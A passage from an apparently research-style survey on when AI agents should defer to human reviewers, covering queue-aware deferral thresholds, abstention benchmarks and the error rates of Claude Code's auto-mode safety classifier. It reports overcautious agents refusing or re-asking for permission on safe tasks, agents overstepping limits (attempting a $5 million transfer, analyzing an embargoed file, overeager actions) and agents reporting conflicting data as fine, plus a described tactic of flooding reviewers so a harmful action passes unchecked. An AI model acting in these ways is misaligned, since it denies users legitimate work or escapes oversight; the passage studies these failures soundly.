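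Grouping similar cases could help, since one person could decide about the new invoices for all 300 agents. But a mistaken approval would then apply to all 300 agents.

### A threshold that depends on the backlog

A filter with a fixed threshold sends the same kinds of cases to reviewers regardless of how many are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticize this practice on social platforms. They cite figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. At two minutes a post and 160 hours a month, a reviewer could check about one in 830 of those posts. Fixed thresholds overload reviewers when borderline posts surge. When few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

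Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to human review if the weighted expected loss from an automatic decision exceeds the estimated loss from delay. They estimate the loss from delay as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best threshold for a language model that answers questions with help from human experts. In each round, a question arrives with the model's answer and a confidence level. The system either gives the answer or puts the question in the experts' queue. It incurs separate penalties for each wrong answer it gives, each deferral, and, in every round, each question still waiting.

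The system should defer if

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of deferral + expected rise in future costs from one more case in the queue

Saketos and colleagues proved that the threshold for deferring an answer to a human never falls as the review queue gets longer, so an answer generally has to be worse before the system should defer it when the backlog is long.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue can hold eight questions. The effect is easiest to calculate for the last question of the run, because no later questions can wait behind it. If b questions are ahead of it, it waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average.

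| Questions already waiting | Total cost of deferring | The system should defer if the answer's chance of being wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 65% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 8 | Queue full | Cannot defer |

Earlier in the run, the penalty for deferring is at least this large, because a new case can also delay the ones after it. So with these penalties, the best policy when seven questions are waiting is to give an answer even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong. That may be tolerable for a trivia question, but not when an agent is about to delete a database.

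### Learning when to trust the model

The system can use the best threshold only if it knows how often the model is right at each confidence level. Saketos and colleagues assume that it starts without this knowledge and learns only from experts' answers to the cases it defers, since nobody checks the answers it gives directly.

This can trap a system that relies on simple averages. If the model gets its first few answers at some confidence level right by luck, the system stops deferring at that level. It then receives no more corrections there, so the mistake persists.

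Saketos and colleagues designed an algorithm called KL-PBD to avoid the trap. It works as follows.

1. For each confidence level, calculate a cautious lower bound on the model's accuracy from the completed reviews. With no reviews, the bound is zero.
2. Treat these bounds as the true accuracies and calculate the best threshold for the present queue.
3. Defer if the bound for the present answer's confidence level is below that threshold.
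4. Update the bounds whenever an expert finishes a case.

The lower bound rises slowly. In a run of 100,000 questions, 20 correct answers out of 20 give a bound of only 50%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. With the costs above, 39 correct answers out of 39 are enough for the algorithm to stop deferring at that level.

The study measures performance by regret, which here is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows all the accuracies from the start and faces the same queue. Let K be the number of confidence levels and T the number of rounds. If the accuracy at every level differs from the relevant thresholds by at least γ, the regret grows no faster than

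K × log(T) / γ

In the worst case, it grows no faster than √(K × T) for K levels and T questions, apart from logarithmic factors. With 21 levels, √(K × T) is about 1,450 after 100,000 questions, or 0.014 per question, and 0.0014 per question after 10 million. Saketos and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve much on these rates.

They tested KL-PBD with small Qwen language models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions. They had each model answer every question 20 times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. On the medical questions, this share was a poor indicator of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger Qwen3 model was right only 79% of the time. The table gives the average regret for that model after 100,000 medical questions, where a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1.

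| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 40 |
| KL-PBD | 100 |
| Same rule with simple averages | 2,237 |
| Same rule, taking the model's confidence at face value | 2,579 |
| A learning algorithm that ignores the queue | 7,611 |

Ignoring the queue did little harm when the experts answered immediately, but when they finished a case in only a fifth of rounds, the algorithms that ignored it had over 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+. Caution could also increase regret. On competition mathematics, where the same model's confidence was more informative, taking it at face value led to a regret of 232, compared with 424 for KL-PBD and 108 for KL-PBD+.

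A policy can have low regret and still make many errors, because regret is measured against an ideal policy that makes errors too. In one simulation, the penalty was 2 for a wrong answer and 3 for a review, so neither KL-PBD nor the ideal policy ever asked an expert, and KL-PBD had zero regret even though 32% of the answers were wrong. In another, raising the penalty for waiting a hundredfold reduced the share of deferred questions from 50% to 23% and the share of correct answers from 91% to 81%.

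The model also assumes that experts are always right. If they erred 10% of the time, the penalty for deferring would rise by 0.1, and with an empty queue the system should defer the last question only if its answer had more than a 41% chance of being wrong, up from 31%. Some of the corrections the system learns from would also be wrong.

For agents, a more serious assumption is that questions are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This rules out the bursts that novelty causes. It also means that KL-PBD cannot detect a change at a confidence level where it already accepts answers without review. If a new tool halves the model's accuracy at that level, the system keeps accepting the answers and receives no corrections. A company could guard against this by having people check a random sample of accepted actions. For the 1,000 agents above, checking one action in 1,000 would take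 about two more reviewers.

### Surges and shared teams

Lykouris and Weng let both the arrival rate of posts and the number of reviewers vary over time, so their model suits surges better. They compare policies by how much the average loss per post exceeds the loss under an ideal use of the reviewers. If a policy relies only on software or only on people, this excess can grow in proportion to the time a post stays in view. Under their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay up 100 times as long, the limit on the excess rises tenfold.

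The system solves the problem of missing feedback differently from KL-PBD. When it is too unsure whether to keep or remove a type of post, it sends one such post to the front of the queue just to learn from it. It allows only one of these at a time, so that learning does not use up the reviewers' hours.

Their reviewers are also always right. A platform can act on a post first and reverse the decision after review, whereas an agent must wait for the reviewer before sending a payment or an email.

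Neither model decides which member of a team should get which case. Mozannar and Sontag's rule doesn't either. Applied to a team, it would send every case to one person if that person were better than the software and all the other reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that limits how many cases each person gets in a batch, such as a day's work. The system estimates how likely the software and each reviewer are to be right about each case, then searches for the best way to divide up the batch.

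When reviewers have limited time, a filter should defer the cases where a reviewer would improve the decision most. Suppose a reviewer has time for one more case. On the first, the filter has a 30% chance of error and the reviewer has a 20% chance. On the second, the filter has a 20% chance and the reviewer has a 2% chance. The reviewer should take the second case, because review lowers the chance of error by 18 percentage points there and by only 10 on the first, even though the filter is more likely to be wrong on the first.

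Alves and colleagues tested their system on simulated bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. The system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The test fixed in advance how many cases each analyst received, so it measured how well the system matched cases to analysts, not how much work it should defer. The method also needs a batch of cases to divide among the analysts, and an agent loses time if it waits for one.

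### Reviewers who tire

A reviewer's accuracy can fall before their available time runs out. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer who improves while warming up and then gets worse as cases accumulate. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. After the peak, each deferral makes later reviews less reliable, so the system has to plan ahead.

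Suppose a reviewer errs on 5% of the first 50 cases they review each day and on 25% after that. The filter errs on 15% of the 50 cases that arrive in the morning and on 30% of the 50 that arrive in the afternoon. A rule that considers each case separately defers all 100, because the reviewer always has the lower error rate. The reviewer then makes 15 errors on average (2.5 in the morning and 12.5 in the afternoon). If the filter instead decides the morning cases itself and defers only the afternoon cases, it makes 7.5 errors on average and the reviewer makes 2.5. The total is 10 errors, with half as many reviews.

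Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues trained a system to make such plans, with upper and lower limits on the human's workload. It was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage they tested. The reviewers were simulated, and their errors depended only on how many cases they had already seen, not on how hard each case was.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that learns from past sessions how a reviewer's accuracy changes over time, instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. It also tracks whether the reviewer's latest decisions were right. The paper tests it on image sorting with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. Compared with an ordinary deferral system, it raised the share of correct decisions from 90.4% to 93.7% for the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, and from 93.9% to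 94.8% for the steadiest.

Most of the gain came from the pattern the system had learned in advance. Withholding all information about the reviewer's recent decisions reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. That information mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, as people may well do in a new situation.

Mou and colleagues warn that their system hands more cases to the software as the reviewer tires, which weakens human oversight if the software is wrong. The system also receives the reviewer's results only on cases it defers, so once it has nearly stopped deferring, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered, for example after lunch. They suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

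Review teams also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil et al., 2026) covers settings where reviewers come and go and their reliability changes. The system finds out only whether the decision-maker it chose was right. The bound on its average regret falls with the cube root of the number of cases, so cutting the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many cases.

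Their system sometimes picks at random among all possible answers and available reviewers in order to learn. In a safety filter, one of those answers would be to allow the action, so the filter would sometimes allow an action it predicts to be harmful. KL-PBD is safer in this respect, because it experiments only by deferring.

### When the queue is full

When reviewers can take no more cases, an agent must either stop or act without review. Saketos and colleagues' system has no option to stop, so when the queue is full, it gives the model's answer even if that answer is doubtful.

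The option to drop the task puts a ceiling on the threshold for acting without review. In the earlier example, where harm loses 999, the threshold was 0.0002 with a reliable reviewer and a loss of 0.2 per review. As the queue grows and the loss per review, including the wait, rises to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.0006. Once that loss exceeds 1.2, dropping the task is better than waiting, so the threshold stays at 0.0012 however long the queue becomes, and the agent should drop any task above it.

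A full queue still makes the agents less safe and less useful. In the illustrative model of risk scores used earlier, a limit of 0.0002 sends about 7% of actions to reviewers. For 1,000 agents that together take 60,000 actions an hour, this would require about 140 reviewers. When the queue is full, roughly 3% of all actions stop and 4% go ahead without the review they would normally get. If the scores are accurate, those unreviewed actions would cause about one harm an hour across all the agents.

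A system's training affects how well it performs when human reviewers are unavailable. Mozannar and Sontag's method lets the model neglect cases that the human handles well and concentrate on the rest. Alves and colleagues object that such a model performs worst on the cases it normally defers, so it becomes unreliable when no one is available to review them. They train the model to judge every case as well as it can and use a separate step to decide when to defer.

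An attacker can exploit either response to a full queue. If actions go ahead unreviewed, the attacker can flood the reviewers with odd but harmless requests and then send a harmful one that no one checks. If unreviewed actions are blocked, the same flood brings the company's agents to a halt.

Before starting a task that may need approval partway through, such as between cancelling one flight and booking another, an agent should check that a reviewer will be free.

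## Experiments on models and agents that can decline to act

Experiments measure how well models and agents tell harmful actions from harmless ones by giving them some cases they should handle and some they should decline. Early experiments mostly tested chatbots that gave a single answer.

### False refusals in single answers

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of plainly safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2025, collected such requests on a much larger scale. It found that models rejecting more toxic requests generally refused more innocent ones too. As Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note, OR-Bench already described refusal as a false binary and called for finer distinctions.

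By 2026, false refusals had become rare on many topics, at least in AI companies' own tests. Anthropic reported very low rates for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests that touch on its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias. However, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. In a broader set of ten tests by another company, Artificial Analysis, about 8% of tasks went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and most of these were science questions. Despite the 8% average, a biologist may lose access to the stronger model almost entirely.

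Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable in that area. It accepted that the model's filters would block some harmless work.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

A bare refusal gives the user nothing, even when much of the request is harmless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe completion, an OpenAI training method meant to reduce this loss. The paper illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 refused the request that sounded suspicious and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise. GPT-5, trained with safe completion, withheld the details, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

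During training, the model earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. But a full answer with only a minor violation, scored at 0.7 for safety, would earn 0.7 and beat it. The penalty for minor violations therefore does much the same job as a harm threshold, and setting it too low would teach the model to accept small risks for more helpfulness.

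Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The version trained with safe completion was safer than the other on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers scored more than a point higher on malicious requests and slightly but significantly higher on harmless and ambiguous ones.

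The large gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a refusal with safety advice a 2, whether or not the user wanted advice. The smaller gains on harmless and ambiguous requests are a better guide to how much usefulness the method recovers. Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's.

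The method also made the remaining failures less severe. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's, though the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive. An agent can sometimes do something similar, for example by drafting an email and leaving the user to send it. But many actions, such as deleting a branch, can't be split into a safe step and a risky one.

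### Models that ignore the stakes

Chow's rule requires a system to become more cautious as the damage from an error grows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models do this. They offered models one point for each correct exam answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for each wrong answer. If the penalty is λ points, a model should answer only when its confidence is at least

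λ / (1 + λ)

This limit is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10, and 99% for a penalty of 100.

The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions that they mostly got wrong. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence to decide whether the model answered, instead of letting it choose. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored worse than the zero they would have got by leaving the whole exam blank.

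According to Wang and colleagues, models often have accurate estimates of their own uncertainty but fail to act on them. On this exam, however, the models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, and the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across the ten models. A separate filter can supply the missing threshold for abstaining, but it also needs a better estimate of the risk than the stated confidence of these models. Several of them were small or inexpensive versions, and stronger models may estimate their confidence better.

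In October 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, most of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, which amounted to a net gain of about 5% of the questions it answered. Training a model to abstain doesn't make its caution adjustable, however. When they retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed, so a company could not use that reward to set a stricter limit for medical questions than for trivia.

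Training the model to be more accurate sometimes made its own confidence signals less reliable, so Zhang and colleagues retrained the filter's confidence estimator on the new model. This largely restored the filter's ability to identify wrong answers. A company that updates its agent but keeps the old filter could miss this loss of reliability.

Results from Yang and colleagues seem to count against keeping the filter separate. They scored each model's choices between solving a problem and passing it on from 0 to 1, with equal weight on both kinds of choice. On mathematics problems, the trained models scored 0.84 and 0.85, while small add-on components that left the model unchanged scored only 0.62 to 0.73. But these components used only the problem as input. In a related test, a method that compared five finished answers scored 0.78, close to the trained model's 0.80. A safety filter receives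 the action an agent proposes, much as Zhang and colleagues' filter receives a finished answer, so the case for keeping it separate still seems good.

### Paired tasks for agents

*AGENTABSTAIN*, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, pairs two versions of each task that differ in one detail of the request, the records or the tools. In one pair, the user asks the agent to cancel a trip only if a check of the traveler's identity succeeds. In the version where the agent should abstain, the checking tool returns an error.

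A program inspects the agent's log for actions that change something, and a language model judges whether the final message declines or asks for clarification. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

The table shows the results for five of the 17 models and the average for all of them.

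| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two scores are far too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. A model that completed a task was no more likely, and if anything slightly less likely, to abstain correctly on that task's twin.

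The type of problem made a large difference. On average, agents handled 67% of pairs correctly when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. In one task, location records placed a user at two points about seven kilometers apart within ten minutes, which is too far to travel on foot in that time. None of the models tested on this task questioned the data. Several ran a tool that checked only the times, then reported that everything was in order.

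The models were also no more careful when the stakes were higher. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending or deleting, and on 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. In an extreme case, three models tried to send $5 million from a personal bank account, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000. These results agree with Wang and colleagues' result on exam questions and suggest that a company can't rely on an agent to abstain more readily when the stakes rise.

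In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had already received that reason from a tool in 74% of failures but continued anyway. GPT-5.4, for example, identified a file as confidential and under embargo, then analyzed it. A separate filter that reads the same tool results might catch such failures. It can do less about the 23% in which the agent never came across the warning.

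Some of the scoring is debatable. In the task with the broken identity check, Opus 4.7 looked up the traveler's account instead and then cancelled the trip. This counts as a failure because the user required a successful check with the proper tool, but some users would have been satisfied. Language models generated all the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. A model also judged the agents' messages, and it disagreed with the majority of human reviewers on 4 of 200.

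GPT-5.5's overall score was fairly stable over three runs, ranging from 52.6% to 55.1%, but its result changed on about 20% of the pairs. An agent that rightly declines a request may therefore carry it out when the user repeats it.

*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) also measured how quickly agents stop. Delay can be harmful if the agent keeps acting. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper adapted existing tests of online shopping, computer commands and question answering so that some tasks became impossible, for instance because the item to buy was missing. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, agents that stopped successfully made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls after the problem became visible, depending on the model.

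### More caution or better judgement

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes a stricter threshold from better judgement. Liu and colleagues calculated two numbers for each model from its hit rate (the share of should-abstain tasks on which it abstained) and its false-alarm rate (the share of should-act tasks on which it abstained).

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

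criterion = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that abstains on 84% of the tasks it should decline and 16% of the tasks it should do has a discrimination of 2 and a criterion of 0. A positive criterion means that the agent leans towards acting.

The last two columns below show the rates that these two numbers imply.

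| Model | Discrimination | Criterion | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 80% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 | 48% | 15% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are about equally good at distinguishing tasks they should do from tasks they should leave alone, but Opus abstains more readily, so it prevents more mistakes but also abstains needlessly about twice as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguishes the tasks better than Gemini 3 Flash, abstaining needlessly just as rarely but recognizing many more of the tasks it should leave alone. If Flash simply became more cautious until its criterion reached zero, it would abstain on 77% of the tasks it should leave alone, but also on 23% of those it should do.

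Half the tasks in the benchmark call for abstention. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 tasks in an office do. At the rates in the tests, Opus 4.7 would correctly abstain on about eight of those 10 and needlessly abstain on about 186 others. Gemini 3 Flash would correctly abstain on about four and needlessly abstain on about 53. Compared with Flash, Opus would make about 38 more needless abstentions for each additional bad task it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a bad action is at least 38 times as harmful as a needless abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro would avoid about two more bad tasks than Flash with almost no extra abstentions.

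These figures probably overstate how often agents abstain needlessly in everyday work, because each harmless task in the benchmark closely resembles one the agent should decline, and most office tasks are less ambiguous.

All 17 models date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. Discrimination rose from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7, although these models also differ in size. In the DeepSeek family, discrimination hardly changed between V3.2 and V4 Pro, but the newer model was more inclined to act, completing more of the tasks it should do and declining fewer of those it should leave alone. Liu and colleagues think training that rewards action could produce this pattern.

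More recently, by contrast, Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. A stricter threshold for refusing could alone explain both changes, although Sonnet 5 may also have become better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones.

### Telling an agent to be careful

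The easiest way to make an agent more cautious is to add an instruction to its prompt. Liu and colleagues tested two versions on three models. The mild version allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if something important was unclear. The strong version required it to check the request for ambiguity and contradictions before acting, and to stop if any check failed.

The strong instruction raised the share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash handled correctly from 40% to 63%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's share from 37% to 58%. Both models became more cautious and got better at telling the tasks apart. But Liu and colleagues wrote this instruction knowing what kinds of trap the benchmark contained, so an ordinary company's instruction might not work as well. The mild instruction, which did not rely on that knowledge, raised the share to 56% for Gemini and 48% for DeepSeek.

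The same strong instruction did more harm than good for Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. The model correctly abstained on 93% of the tasks it should leave alone, up from 79%, but completed only 56% of those it should do, down from 76%. Its overall score fell from 59% to 51%, while its ability to tell the two kinds of task apart hardly changed. In the example with ten bad tasks in 1,000, the instruction would prevent about 1.4 more bad actions and add about 217 needless abstentions, or about 156 for each bad action prevented.

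The software that connects a model to its tools can also change how cautious the model is. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 to another agent program, OpenClaw, it abstained correctly 92% of the time and completed 70% of the tasks it should have done. Its overall score rose to 64%, above the best result in the main experiment. A company therefore needs to test the whole agent, including the prompt and this software.

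### The claim that quitting costs almost nothing

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, reported a much better bargain. They tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Each model worked under three different prompts:

- The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting.
- The simple prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time.
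- The specified prompt ordered it to quit if no available action was clearly safe, or if it needed more information to act safely and had no safe way to get it.

In one scenario, the agent must move a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. In the paper's illustration, the agent with the baseline prompt assumes the first address is right and sends the money. With the simple prompt, it recognizes the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. With the specified prompt, it stops and asks which address to use.

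On scales from 0 to 3, the specified prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by 0.17 with almost no loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that developers could add quit instructions to existing agents immediately.

The averages combine very different models. The next table shows six of them, with scores under the baseline prompt followed by those under the specified prompt. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows the safety score each model would have had if it had quit the same share of tasks at random, before doing anything, and otherwise behaved as it did under the baseline prompt.

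| Model | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness | Safety with random quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 | 1.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.45 |

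Five of the six open models quit less than 9% of their tasks, so they had little opportunity to lose helpfulness by quitting. Helpfulness fell by an average of about 0.10 for the six proprietary models, three times the headline figure, and by 0.31 for GPT-4o. The averages also contain some noise, since Llama 3.1 8B's helpfulness score rose slightly even though it never quit.

An agent that quits before taking any action earns the full 3 points for safety, so even random quitting would have produced large gains. Among the six proprietary models, only GPT-5 did better than random quitting. The others didn't necessarily quit at random, because an agent may have taken a risky step before it stopped, which lowers its score. But the rise in safety scores alone is weak evidence that they chose the right tasks to quit.

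The helpfulness score also includes credit for tasks the agent quit, so it doesn't measure how much work was finished. A language model, Qwen3-32B, rated how likely the agent was to have achieved what the scenario expected. Its instructions allow for a necessary question and ask for a clear explanation when the agent can't finish. Claude 4 Sonnet's average score was 1.03. Even if every task it continued had earned the maximum of 3 points, those tasks would have contributed only 0.83 to that average, so the rest must have come from tasks it quit. Giving credit for quitting is reasonable in the Bitcoin case, where a question is more helpful than a gamble, but a user with a deadline still has to answer the question and wait for the transfer.

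Quitting could not reduce the agents' helpfulness much, because most scored only about 1 under the baseline prompt, which on this scale means a small chance of having achieved the goal. Bonagiri and colleagues reasonably infer that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly.

The most serious limitation is the choice of scenarios. Every ToolEmu scenario is built around a vague instruction and a potential harm, and the simulator is designed to make failure more likely. The experiment therefore includes no ordinary harmless work, which is where false refusals occur. An agent that quits 72% of dangerous tasks might quit 5% of routine ones or 50%.

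### The same idea with harmless tasks included

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones in personnel management and computer operations. The safe scenarios were versions of hazardous ones in which the user supplied the missing information or permission.

When its prompt told it to be careful, GPT-4o blocked 83% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53% without the instruction. But it completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios, down from 19. The instruction made it ask again for confirmation that the user had already clearly given. GPT-4o lost much less usefulness in the quitting study. The two results aren't directly comparable because the prompts and scoring differ, but they show how a test made up of risky tasks can miss most of the damage to ordinary work.

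| Model | Safe scenarios completed without instruction | With instruction | With separate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 24 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 15 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The instruction made some models more useful. As in Liu and colleagues' tests, the Claude models were already cautious and became too cautious. But GPT-4o also became too cautious, even though it had tended to act in those tests, so a model's initial caution doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to such an instruction.

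The separate checkpoint works like a safety filter. Before each tool call, it checks that the agent has all the required information and that the system is in the expected state. A separate copy of GPT-4o then reads the conversation and decides whether the user has authorized the action. With this checkpoint, the seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed between 75% and 92% of the safe ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suspect that in some of the remaining hazardous scenarios, the agent declined on its own without calling a tool, so the checkpoint had nothing to block.

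These results favor separate filters over instructions, but the test was small and its design favored the checkpoint, which looks for the same three kinds of missing condition that the researchers used to construct the scenarios. Completing 22 of only 24 safe scenarios is compatible with a true completion rate of about 73% to 99%. The improvement over agents without any instruction is hard to attribute to blocking alone, since a check that only stops actions can't make an agent finish more tasks. Differences in the prompts or in the feedback the agents received may explain part of it.

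Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe the balance between safety and usefulness as adjustable. But they report results for only one setting of the authorization check, so their experiment doesn't show how many more valid approvals a stricter setting would reject.

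## Error rates of safety filters in use

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's checkpoint let agents finish most of 24 safe scenarios, but 24 scenarios are too few to measure a false-refusal rate below 1%. Filters in daily use check enough actions for rates that low to be measured. The most complete public data is on auto mode in Claude Code, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the product.

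### What the classifier checks

Claude Code first applies any permission rules the user has written, such as one that always allows a particular test command. It then allows file reads and most edits inside the working folder. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the launch of helper agents. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run any program, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

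The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, followed by a few exceptions. The classifier then checks whether the user authorized the action. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

The classifier's quick first stage and slower second stage receive the same material and differ only in their final instruction. The second stage runs only on actions the first has flagged, so it can overturn a block but never add one. It can therefore only reduce false refusals and increase misses.

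Anthropic also tried changing the classifier's input. The classifier did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when the input included the agent's explanations and tool results. Without the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic measured false refusals on its employees' use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had allowed, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

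| Measure | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals, real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, artificial data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session with 500 checked actions, the first stage alone would falsely refuse about 42 (8.5%), while the two stages together would falsely refuse about 2 (0.4%). If the errors were independent, 13% of such sessions would have no false refusals with both stages, compared with practically none with the first stage alone.

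The false-refusal rate is fairly precise, since 40 errors in 10,000 actions imply a true rate of about 0.3% to 0.5% for this kind of work. The miss rate is much less certain because 17% of 52 actions is only nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The rise from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of only five or six actions, although the larger set of artificial leaks shows a similar pattern.

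The 52 cases may also be easier to catch than average. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same actions, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

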